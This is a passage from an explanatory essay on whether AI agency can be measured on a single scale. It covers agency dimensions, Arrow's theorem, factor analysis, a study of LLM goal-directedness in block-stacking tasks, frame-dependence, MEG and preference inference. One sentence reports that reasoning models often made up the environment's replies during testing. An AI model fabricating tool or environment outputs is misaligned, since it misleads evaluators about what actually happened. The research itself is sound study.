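|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chatbot) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (chatbot that can operate software) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Only autonomy and efficacy appear on both lists, but their definitions differ. Dung thinks a plain chatbot lacks autonomy, because it does nothing until someone prompts it, and lacks efficacy, because it produces only text. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for each. They counted its ability to solve a problem within a conversation as partial autonomy, and its influence on what people think and decide as an effect on the world.

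The remaining dimensions differ more. Dung has no dimension for generality, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have none for intentionality, since they don't require an agent to have mental states like ours. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* lists preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks), independent operation and goal persistence. It omits both efficacy and generality, and cautions that its three dimensions may not be sufficient. All three lists include something like autonomy and something about goals, but the goal dimensions cover different properties: whether the system has goals, how complicated they are, and how persistently the system pursues them.

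The choice of dimensions can decide whether two systems are comparable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude as more general than the Waymo car and the car as more autonomous than Claude, so neither is at least equal to the other on every dimension. If we remove generality, the car is ahead or level on every remaining dimension, so by Dung's rule it has more agency. People who agree on every fact about both systems could therefore disagree about whether their agency can be compared.

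### A self-driving car and a chatbot

We can still try to combine all four dimensions into one score. Adding the levels puts the car ahead of Claude, 14 to 13, but counting generality three times puts Claude ahead, 19 to 18. The two have the same level of goal complexity, so the car scores higher exactly when the weights on autonomy and efficacy add up to more than the weight on generality.

Either weighting can be justified. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel connect efficacy with the risk of material harm, and generality with the range of human work that a system might displace. A road-safety regulator might therefore want a score that depends mainly on autonomy and efficacy, while a labour economist might want one that depends mainly on generality. They could choose these different weightings without either being mistaken about the car or the chatbot.

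The sums have another problem, which even the right weights wouldn't solve. The levels are ordinal, so we could replace 0 to 5 with any other rising numbers without losing information. An agent at level 1 of generality masters one game, at level 2 a family of similar tasks such as board games, and at level 3 tasks of quite different kinds, such as linguistic and logical ones. The step from level 2 to level 3 looks bigger than the step from level 1 to level 2. Suppose we number the generality levels 0, 1, 2, 5, 8 and 12 to reflect this. Every system stays at the same level, but with equal weights Claude now outscores the car 15 to 14. Average temperatures don't have this problem. If July was warmer than June on average in Celsius, it was also warmer in Fahrenheit.

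One of the dimensions, efficacy, already contains a trade-off of this kind. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign efficacy levels using a grid that combines the size of a system's impact with the type of environment. A program with comprehensive control of a simulated world gets a 3, and so does a robot that can make only minor changes to the physical world. They acknowledge that these weightings might need adjusting for particular uses.

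### What could fix the exchange rate

A better formula won't help if all we have are ordinal levels. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about voting also applies here, with dimensions in the role of voters. Suppose we want a method that produces a complete and consistent ranking of systems, whatever their profiles. A system that is ahead of another on every dimension should rank higher overall. The ranking of any two systems should depend only on which of them is ahead on each dimension, because ordinal levels contain no other information about the pair. Arrow showed that with three or more systems to rank, the only methods that meet these conditions let a single dimension settle every comparison in which the systems differ on it, which in effect treats that dimension as agency.

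To avoid this result, we need to know how much of one dimension is worth how much of another. Better scales for some of the dimensions wouldn't be enough. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) discusses concepts such as democracy and welfare, whose dimensions may have different types of scale, and considers an impossibility theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about combining such dimensions. It still proposes a qualitative framework meant to make overall comparisons meaningful.

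In physics, a measurable effect sometimes determines how to weigh one attribute against another. A 10-gram bullet travelling at 800 metres per second is faster than a 5-kilogram ball rolling at 2 metres per second, but the ball is heavier. The work needed to stop each is half its mass times the square of its speed, which is 3,200 joules for the bullet and 10 for the ball. The time a given force takes to stop each is proportional to its mass times its speed, which is 8 kilogram-metres per second for the bullet and 10 for the ball. In both cases the effect sets the weights for mass and speed, so nobody has to choose them. But "amount of motion" turned out to cover two quantities, energy and momentum, which weight mass and speed differently.

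The obvious way to weigh generality against autonomy is by how much each improves a system's success in steering outcomes. We could fix a set of tasks and compare how much one more step of each raises the success rate, but the result would depend on the tasks. Extra generality adds almost nothing for taxi rides in one city, while it might help more than anything else for a mixed list of office jobs. An exchange rate between the two would need either an agreed list of tasks or a reason to think that one list is the right one, and so far there seems to be neither.

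### A common factor

If the dimensions of agency rose and fell together, a system that was ahead on one would usually be ahead on the others, so most reasonable weightings would give the same ranking. Arrow's theorem wouldn't rule out such a ranking, because it concerns methods that must work for every possible set of profiles, and the sets that cause trouble would hardly ever occur. We might also suspect that a single underlying quantity was causing the pattern.

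Psychologists have argued about an inference like this for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even in subjects as different as Classics and music. He explained this with a general factor of intelligence, *g*. Each child's score on a test is partly due to *g* and partly to something specific to that test:

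score on test *i* = λᵢ · g + sᵢ

The test's loading, λᵢ, sets how strongly its scores depend on *g*. If scores are standardised and the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to each other, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Four tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 should show a correlation of 0.72 between the first two and 0.42 between the last two. The product of these correlations is 0.30, and pairing the tests in either of the other two ways gives the same result (0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56). Spearman could therefore test his theory without measuring *g* directly, much as Regnault could test a type of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. Later data didn't fit a single factor exactly, and psychologists added narrower ones, but the positive correlations among ability tests have held up very well.

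A general factor of agency would be attractive because its loadings would come from data rather than from anyone's purposes. But for several reasons, finding one wouldn't settle whether agency is a single attribute.

Other causes can produce the same correlations. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that Spearman's pattern would also appear if the mind had many small, unrelated abilities and each test drew on a random sample of them. Two tests would then correlate to the extent that their samples overlapped, without any *g*. Even two strongly correlated measures may measure different quantities. *Mapping Multi-Dimensionality*, a note on the statistics of testing, describes two sets of test items that correlate at 0.79 and points out that this is roughly the correlation between height and weight in growing children. Analysing the two sets together, while still treating them as two dimensions, made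 the estimates more accurate overall, but possibly less accurate for students in whom the two dimensions weren't related in the usual way.

The psychologist Joel Michell objected that correlations don't show that an attribute is a quantity. An attribute is a quantity only if differences in it add up, so that one difference can be twice another. Michell argued that this is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence, and that psychologists had mostly assumed it when they turned test answers into numbers. If Skow is right about temperature, thermometry also lacked such evidence for a long time. So the objection doesn't rule out a scale of agency, but it does mean that correlations would support at most an ordering.

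Denny Borsboom, who works on the foundations of psychological measurement, also argued that a factor that accounts for differences between people need not correspond to anything inside a single person. He argued too that things may correlate because they cause one another. For example, insomnia leads to tiredness, and tiredness to poor concentration, without a hidden quantity that produces all three. Some dimensions of agency could easily be related in this way. People tend to give more freedom to systems that plan well, so planning and autonomy might correlate across the systems in use simply because of how people deploy them.

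AI also makes any such correlation less dependable, since engineers can build one ability without the others. Dung observes that all living things have at least minimal goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, while artificial systems may lack any of them. A factor that worked well for animals might therefore fail for machines. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table, efficacy and goal complexity put the four systems in nearly the same order, but the most autonomous system, the car, is less general than either chatbot. We can't infer how the dimensions are related in general from four systems chosen to illustrate contrasts. That would require measuring every dimension on a large and varied set of systems, which nobody seems to have done.

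### How much of its ability does a model use?

Researchers have gone further with a single dimension. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal that someone gives it. They wanted to separate this from ability itself, and they criticised earlier measures, including MEG, for treating goal-directedness as task performance. A model that fails may be trying hard at something it can't do. They defined:

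goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

All three results are averages. A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow and 0 if it does no better than chance. One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. With five blocks to choose from, picking two at random gives 15 cm on average, and always picking the tallest two gives 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures so poorly that it could average only 17 cm with full effort, and it actually averages 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75. If it averaged 17 cm, it would score 1, even though it would still sometimes choose the wrong blocks.

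Two mice can have the same MEG but different scores on Everitt and colleagues' definition. Suppose both go to the cheese eight times in ten, one because it sees badly and the other because it is careless. If we take the true position of the cheese as what each mouse observes, both have an MEG of 0.28 bits. On Everitt and colleagues' definition, the short-sighted mouse scores 1, because it couldn't do better, and the careless one scores 0.6.

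The difficult part is finding out what a model could do with full effort. Everitt and colleagues split each task into subtasks, tested the model on each one separately, and simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed every part equally well there. For the tower task, they asked the model to estimate the height of one block from noisy measurements, and let it take as many as it liked. They then added its typical errors to the true heights of a set of blocks, picked the two that looked tallest, and recorded the true height of a tower made from those two. They ran 10,000 simulations for each setting.

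In Information Gathering, the first of four main tasks, the model has to measure the blocks and then build the tallest two-block tower. In Cognitive Effort, it knows the heights and has to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible, by thinking of possible arrangements, evaluating them and choosing the best. In Plan and Execute, the model also has to build the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action replaces the one it chose and a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage appears. The Combined task also leaves out the heights, so the model has to measure, plan and build.

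Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also tried models trained to reason at length before answering, but those often made up the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. All eight are now several generations old, so the results may not hold for current models.

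Most of the models didn't use their abilities fully, even with five blocks or fewer. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing so. Conversation length didn't seem to be the main cause, although long conversations can make models perform worse. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation than when they faced the whole task at once.

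Goal-directedness also differed from success. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness in that task because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement in isolation but no better than the others at the full task.

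The models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is the finding most relevant to a single scale. The evidence doesn't include correlation coefficients. Two other tests gave similar rankings. In one, a tower of blocks collapsed partway through and the researchers looked at whether the model rebuilt it. The ranking matched except among the Gemini models. The other test counted how many measurements a model took when its only task was to estimate a height, and the ranking matched except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. This second match depends on using the median count. The mean shows much less of a pattern, which the researchers attributed to weaker models getting stuck repeating the same measurement.

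Encouragement had a moderate effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better at Information Gathering when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities should have allowed. Goal-directedness is less stable than height, since one sentence in a prompt can shift it, but the modest size of the shift fits the researchers' view that it is a property of the model and not only of the task.

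The method is circular, much as early thermometry was. To measure how much of its ability a model uses, we need to know its ability, which we estimate from tests where the model may also be using only part of it. If that happens on the subtasks, we underestimate the model's ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues assumed that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones. They argued that the gap between the two supports this, because if the assumption were false, the models would have scored as fully goal-directed, or the length of the conversation would have explained the gap. This is reasonable evidence that models use more of their ability on short tasks, but it doesn't show that they use all of it. A researcher could treat the subtask results as a provisional standard and correct them later, as Regnault did with his mercury thermometers.

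Models also soon scored near the top of the scale. *GDM paper*, an online commentary on the study, puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95%, and even GPT-4 above 70%. It concludes that we can't tell from these tasks whether later models are more goal-directed than Claude 3.7. It adds that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into subtasks whose results predict the result of the whole task.

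In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way through simulated grids to a goal square. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference to the results. This resembles Regnault's comparability, since situations of equal difficulty gave the same reading. But on larger grids with more walls, the model chose the best move less often. A measure based only on its moves would have made it look less goal-directed there, although it may simply have found those grids harder. The model was also easily distracted by a useless key, which it picked up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it toward the key. Arghal and colleagues concluded that characterising how a model pursues a goal requires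 looking inside it as well as at its behaviour.

These results make it plausible that goal-directedness, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, is a fairly stable trait of a language model, at least when the model is stacking blocks. They provide no evidence of a common factor behind agency as a whole. All eight models had the same blocks and the same set of actions in each task, so the experiment couldn't show whether goal-directedness goes together with efficacy or with autonomy. The measure also couldn't serve as a score for agency by itself. A thermostat that always does the one thing it can do would score 1, while a brilliant chess program that stops its search early would score less, because the formula divides out ability. Agency is a capacity, so a measure of it would have to include ability and specify how much it counts.

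## Does the score depend on boundaries and variables?

Even if everyone agreed on which dimensions make up agency and how much each one counts, to score a particular system they would still have to decide where it ends, which variables to record, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. Abel and colleagues argue that these decisions can change the result and that the system itself doesn't determine them. They call a set of such decisions a reference frame and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to one.

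In "Agency Is Frame-Dependent," a frame consists of four choices, one for each condition in the paper's definition of agency: a boundary, a set of causal variables for judging whether the system is the source of its actions, a test for having a goal, and a test for adapting. (The test for a goal raises a separate problem, because it depends largely on what an interpreter finds useful.) The paper treats each choice as arbitrary and concludes that agency is arbitrary too, because a system must meet all four conditions to have it.

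Abel and colleagues' argument is philosophical. They did not formally define a frame or prove that agency depends on one, and they named both as next steps. The argument therefore depends on its examples, some of which are much stronger than others.

### Where the agent ends

The first example comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who imagined a person holding a stick. We might count the stick as part of her if she uses it to feel her way through a dark room, since she both acts and perceives through it, but probably not if she is only carrying it home.

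This alone doesn't show much, because with and without the stick we are asking about two different objects. A person might weigh 70 kg without the stick and 71 kg with it, and nobody concludes that mass is relative to a frame. Abel and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered that their case doesn't depend on boundaries alone. In a stronger argument about boundaries, the whole set-up stays the same and only the line between agent and environment moves.

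In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) considered a program that learns to play a video game from images of the screen. Programmers usually shrink the images before the program's neural network processes them. We can treat the shrinking as part of the environment or part of the agent without changing what the program does. But this choice changes the standard for judging the program, because the best possible policy depends on what information we say the environment provides.

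In a simplified version of one of Jiang's examples, a player spends most of a game loading a coin, and can raise its chance of landing heads from 50% to at most 90%. Someone then tosses the coin and the player has to call it, but the player's eyesight is too poor to see how it landed. If we count the blur as part of the environment, the best policy is to load the coin as far as possible and call heads, which wins 90% of the time. If we count the blur as part of the agent, the environment provides a clear view of the coin. The best policy is then to look and call whatever is showing, which always wins and makes loading the coin pointless. A player who loads the coin fully and calls heads therefore gets a perfect score if the blur belongs to the environment, but falls ten percentage points short of the best policy if it belongs to the agent.

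This affects measures of agency that compare a system with the best it could do. Everitt and colleagues' goal-directedness ratio is 1 for this player if we treat poor eyesight as a limit on the player's abilities, and (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8 if we don't.

However, Jiang found quantities that don't depend on the boundary. The player wins 90% of games wherever we draw the line, which anyone can check by counting wins. Jiang then rebuilt the theory of one standard learning algorithm so that its guarantees don't depend on the boundary. In a toy problem where the learner was certain to average a reward of 0.5, the usual theory guaranteed 0.5 on one boundary and only −0.5 on another, while the new theory guaranteed 0.5 on both. So boundary dependence is sometimes a defect in the theory that a better theory can remove. But in the coin game, the quantity that doesn't depend on the boundary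 is the raw success rate, and success rates at different tasks can't be compared without adjusting for difficulty.

### Would it act differently if the world did?

To judge whether a system is the source of its actions, Abel and colleagues use a causal test from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). That paper defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe blocks it well, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent under this definition.

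Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75, choosing left gets the cheese with probability 0.70, so a mouse that is after the cheese will switch once it has had enough trials to learn this. It will also switch if the ice stays as it was and the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left. Switching in response to these changes is the evidence that the mouse is an agent.

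The test uses two kinds of variables. Object-level variables record what happens in one trial, such as the direction the mouse chose, the square it reached and whether it got the cheese. Mechanism variables record the rules behind those events, such as how slippery the ice is and what decision rule the mouse follows. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether any other mechanism changes in response. To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenter also cuts causal connections. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

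Kenton and colleagues proved that this procedure correctly labels every decision and every goal in a model, under assumptions that include perfectly rational agents. But someone must first choose the model's variables. If they leave out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its goal. It also labels whatever the mouse's decision directly affects as a decision if the mouse's actual decision is left out. Kenton and colleagues concluded that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on how the system is modeled. They added that the model's level of detail may determine whether the procedure finds any agents at all.

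Whether a thermostat passes the test also depends on whether its design process is included. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat alone fails. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Similarly, most programs trained by reinforcement learning fail the test once training is finished, although the training process passes.

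These cases don't all support Abel and colleagues equally. Leaving out the cheese is a mistake, and adding it to the model corrects the label. Early thermometer makers who ignored the expansion of the glass also got wrong readings, but this didn't make temperature relative. The thermostat alone and the thermostat with its designers are two systems, and the test gives a definite result for each.

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the causal test, raise a more troubling objection. They drew the causal model of a mouse and its cheese in two ways, with and without separate mechanism variables. The two drawings represent essentially the same model, but the procedure finds an agent in only one. The definition doesn't specify what makes a variable a mechanism, so it gives no reason to prefer either drawing.

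### Adaptive to what?

The engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it is adaptive to. Abel and colleagues quote him in support of their claim about adaptation. A thermostat adapts in the sense that its output changes with its reading, but not in the sense of changing its rule, since it always gives the same output for the same reading. A thermostat that learns when its owners get up is still ambiguous. It changes how it responds to a given reading, but we can also describe it as following one fixed rule that takes its entire history as input. Abel and several co-authors had argued in 2023 that whether any policy counts as adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour we treat as meaningful.

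Salt dissolves well in water and hardly at all in oil, so chemists have to specify the liquid when they state salt's solubility, but they can then measure it precisely. Similarly, a thermostat adapts to a change in room temperature but not to a rewired heater, and both are facts about the thermostat. Zadeh's point therefore implies that a system has many degrees of adaptation, one for each thing it might adapt to, but not that adaptation is unmeasurable or arbitrary. A single scale would have to pick one of these degrees or combine them, and combining them requires choosing weights, as combining dimensions of agency does.

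### Recording the same movement in two ways

MEG compares how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour with how well a random guess does, and the score can depend on which variables we use to describe that behaviour. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats, if we record each move as "toward" or "away". If we instead record the moves as north, south, east or west, and only one direction leads to the cheese, the goal still predicts every move, but a random guess is right a quarter of the time instead of half. The score rises to ln 4, or 1.39 nats, even though the mouse's behaviour hasn't changed.

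Doubling the first record's score gives the second's for this mouse, but not for others. The table gives scores in nats for four mice, assuming the two extra directions never lead to cheese and no mouse takes them.

| Mouse | Toward or away | Four directions |
|---|---|---|
| Always heads for the cheese | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Heads for it 8 times in 10 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Picks toward or away at random | 0 | 0.14 |
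| Always heads away from it | 0.69 | 0.29 |

No formula can turn the first column into the second, because 0.69 becomes 1.39 for one mouse and 0.29 for another. The ranking also changes, since the mouse that always heads away outscores the careless one only in the first column. These problems arise partly because MEG gives no minus sign to policies that do worse than chance. Adding one would preserve the ranking of these four mice, but the zero point would still move. The third mouse scores 0 in the first record and 0.14 in the second, where its avoidance of two useless directions counts as slight evidence that it wants the cheese. Dividing by the maximum possible score doesn't make the records agree either, since the careless mouse then gets 0.28 in one and 0.48 in the other.

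Recording more detail doesn't always change the score. Suppose we also note which front foot the mouse leads with. There are again four options, two toward the cheese and two away from it, but every mouse keeps its score from the first column. The score depends on the share of the listed options that serve the goal. Listing four directions lowers that share because it adds two options that don't serve the goal.

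For a mouse, we could perhaps settle the list of possible actions by checking whether it can go north or south. This is harder for a chatbot. If we treat each word as a choice from a list of 50,000, the chatbot can score up to 10.8 nats a word, but if we record only whether it agreed to a request or refused, it can score at most 0.69 nats for the whole answer.

The score also depends on the choice of target. A mouse that always goes right scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese, but it scores 0.69 if the target is its own direction of movement, because the goal of going right predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledged that every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score with respect to its own actions if we consider a wide enough range of utility functions. They concluded that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would tell us little. A system can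 also score misleadingly low if it pursues something nobody thought to measure. Almost identical policies can get very different scores, though the researchers thought that testing systems under changed conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might reduce this problem.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* interprets MEG as evidence of goal-directedness, so we should expect the score to depend on which variables we look at. But this interpretation also makes MEG less suitable as a scale. A DNA match is stronger evidence of a suspect's guilt than a footprint, but it doesn't make him guiltier. Likewise, a higher MEG score can be stronger evidence that a system is goal-directed without meaning that the system is more goal-directed.

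### How velocity avoids the problem

Even if agency is relative to a frame, it may still be measurable. Suppose a passenger walks toward the front of a train at 5 km/h while the train travels at 100 km/h. Her velocity is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. For any passenger, we can convert one figure into the other by adding or subtracting the train's velocity, without knowing anything else about them. (Close to the speed of light the rule is more complicated, but there still is one.) Some quantities are also the same in both frames. The walking passenger is moving 5 km/h faster than a seated one, whether we measure from the train or from the ground.

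The table of mice shows that MEG has no such conversion rule. To get from one record to the other, we have to recalculate each mouse's score from what it did. MacDermott and colleagues did prove a weaker relation between scores for different targets. Suppose a system's decisions can affect a distant target only through certain intermediate variables. If we allow any utility function, the system must score at least as high for the intermediate variables as for the distant target. Informally, they say that an agent that is goal-directed toward next week must also be goal-directed toward tomorrow. So choosing the nearer target can't lower the score, but the proof doesn't give the size of any increase.

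The invariants found so far are also limited. MEG stays the same when we rescale the utility function, and the average reward of a fixed policy stays the same when we move the boundary. Neither gives us a quantity that is comparable across tasks and also stays the same when the list of options changes.

### Many agents or one

Work on groups comes closer to a conversion rule. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) asked when we can treat several agents as a single agent. They used causal abstraction, a method for checking whether a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. The method translates both the values of the variables and the interventions from the detailed model into the simple one. The summary is faithful if intervening in the detailed model and then translating the outcome always gives the same result as translating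 the intervention first and carrying it out in the simple model.

They applied this to a type of learning program made up of an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action the critic rates highest. A detailed model of the program has two agents, and neither has reward as its goal. The actor's goal is a high rating from the critic, and the critic's goal is accurate prediction. Yet the program as a whole seems to seek reward. Kenton and colleagues had suggested a simpler model with one reward-seeking agent and said, without proof, that it was also accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the simple model is a faithful summary of the detailed one. The two models differ in how many agents they include and what goals those agents have, but they are consistent, and we can translate from one to the other.

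They also proved a limit on what redescription can do. If no part of a supposed agent would change its behaviour in response to changes elsewhere in the system, the whole can't be an agent in any interesting sense, as long as the coarser description still distinguishes the situations that the whole responds to. This works somewhat like an invariant, because describing a pile of rocks more coarsely can't turn it into an agent. But the result only shows when agency is absent, and a scale would also have to measure how much is present.

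Jørgensen and colleagues tried to measure degrees of collective agency in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens of each country voted on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with its own utility function. They compared the prediction errors with those of a baseline that ignored the changes.

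| Voting method | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Voters pay for their effect on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median preference wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating countries as agents removed 95% of the baseline error under the first method and 89% under the second, but made predictions slightly worse under the third. This fits the intuition that a country run by a different random citizen each time isn't pursuing anything consistently. We still can't carry these percentages over to other systems as amounts of agency, because they depend on the baseline, the preference changes the researchers simulated, and the form they assumed for a country's utility function. The researchers also trained a neural network to find the translation between citizens and countries, so a poor result may only mean the network failed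 to find a good translation.

Causal abstraction can show that two frames are compatible, but it doesn't convert a score in one frame into a score in the other. The two records of the mouse's moves seem compatible in this sense, since "away" could cover all three directions that miss the cheese, but their MEG scores differ. The rule for velocities leaves no choice about how to translate between frames, whereas Jørgensen and colleagues put no general restrictions on how to translate interventions, because they think any restrictions should depend on the context.

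### Entropy has the same problem

Entropy, which is closely related to temperature, depends on the choice of variables. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whose principle of maximum entropy MacDermott and colleagues used to build MEG, argued in 1965 that a physical system's entropy depends both on the system and on which macroscopic variables, such as volume or chemical composition, we choose to measure and control.

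Jaynes later illustrated this with the mixing of gases. A partition divides a box in half, with one mole of gas on each side at the same temperature and pressure. If the two gases are the same, removing the partition doesn't change the entropy. If they are different, they mix, and the entropy rises by 2R ln 2 (where R is the gas constant), or about 11.5 joules per kelvin. If they are two varieties of argon that chemists can't yet tell apart, those chemists will say the entropy stays the same. A later chemist, who has found a membrane that lets only one variety through, will say it rises by 11.5 joules per kelvin. Jaynes thought both were right, given the variables they could control. With the membrane, the later chemist can get up to about 3,400 joules of work out of the mixing at room temperature, while the earlier chemists can't get any.

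Dependence on chosen variables therefore can't be enough to disqualify a quantity from science. Temperature itself is less exposed to the problem than entropy, because it depends only on how entropy changes as energy increases:

1/T = ∂S/∂E

Here S is entropy and E is energy, and the other variables stay fixed. The extra entropy of mixing is the same at every energy, so it doesn't affect the slope, and all the chemists get the same temperature. Recording the mouse's leading foot is harmless for a similar reason, since it doubles the good and bad options alike. Recording four directions is more like discovering hidden states that are more common at some energies than at others, which would change the slope and therefore the temperature. But such states would also affect how much heat the gas absorbs as it warms, so a physicist could detect them with a calorimeter. No comparable instrument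 seems to exist for checking which options belong on an agent's list.

In some systems, temperature does depend on which variables we choose. The electrons in a lit fluorescent tube are at roughly 10,000 kelvins, while the gas atoms around them are not far above room temperature. Physicists therefore give the tube two temperatures. When someone switches it off, collisions soon bring the electrons and the atoms to the same temperature, and it no longer matters which of them we measure.

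## Does the score depend on who interprets the system?

Suppose two people agree on a mouse's boundary, on which of its moves to record and on what would count as adapting. They watch it turn toward the cheese 20 times in a row. One says it wants cheese, and the other says it wants nothing and follows smells out of habit. Watching more closely may not help, because they already agree about what the mouse does. They differ over the remaining part of a reference frame, the test for having a goal. Abel and colleagues suggested choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, an idea they took from Dennett. This makes agency less arbitrary only if one interpretation predicts better than all the others.

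### Patterns that are really there

Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it should believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. In the physical stance, we instead predict its behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two stances using some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near 20 °C" are about equally simple. The neural network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo is much easier to describe by the goal of winning than by its enormous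 list of weights, even when it doesn't search ahead.

Dennett denied that goals exist only in the mind of whoever finds them useful. He imagined Martians who could predict the movement of every particle on Earth. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares, they would foresee his exact finger movements. But the broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements or words, and the Martians would miss what these have in common. In his 1991 paper "Real Patterns", Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item. "Stripes, except for these 12 dots" is shorter than a list of every dot in a striped picture, whether or not anyone has noticed the stripes.

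The same paper allows that two people may see different patterns in the same data, each with its own exceptions, and that both may predict well enough to win money by betting. Dennett thought there might then be no further fact about which pattern is right. On his view, how well an interpretation predicts is objective, but several interpretations may be equally good.

### One mouse, four explanations

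If nothing restricts the interpretation, any goal fits any behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) is about AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them. To explain behaviour by a goal, we need a reward function, which measures how good each action is in each situation, and what the paper calls a planner, a rule that turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the system's skill, biases and mistakes. We observe only the policy and have to infer both the planner and the reward function.

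For a mouse that always heads for the cheese, these pairs all fit:

- It wants cheese and is good at getting it.
- It wants to avoid cheese, but always picks the worst move for that purpose.
- It wants nothing. Its reward is zero whatever happens, and its planner produces the same moves for any reward function.
- It doesn't care about cheese, but each move it makes is rewarding in itself at that moment, and it picks the most rewarding one.

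Even if we assume the mouse is rational, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits every policy, because no action is worse than any other. Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that for any reward function and any policy, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy.

The ambiguity between what an agent wants and how well it chooses is worse than others researchers already knew about. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but that is only a change of units. A mouse that turns right may want the cheese there or may just like turning right, and we can find out which by moving the cheese. But moving the cheese can't distinguish a mouse that likes cheese and chooses well from one that hates cheese and always chooses badly, because both would follow it wherever we put it.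 Armstrong and Mindermann assumed an observer who already knows the entire policy, so watching the agent longer would add no information.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the sensible one. They measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and reward function. Any such pair determines the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But given the policy, a few short instructions are enough to build the explanation in which the mouse wants nothing, or the one in which every move is its own reward. Those explanations are therefore about as simple as any could be. The explanation in which the mouse hates cheese is about as simple as the one in which it wants cheese, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function turns one into the other. For human beings, they argued, a sensible account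 of someone's wants and biases is probably more complex than the explanations that only copy the person's behaviour.

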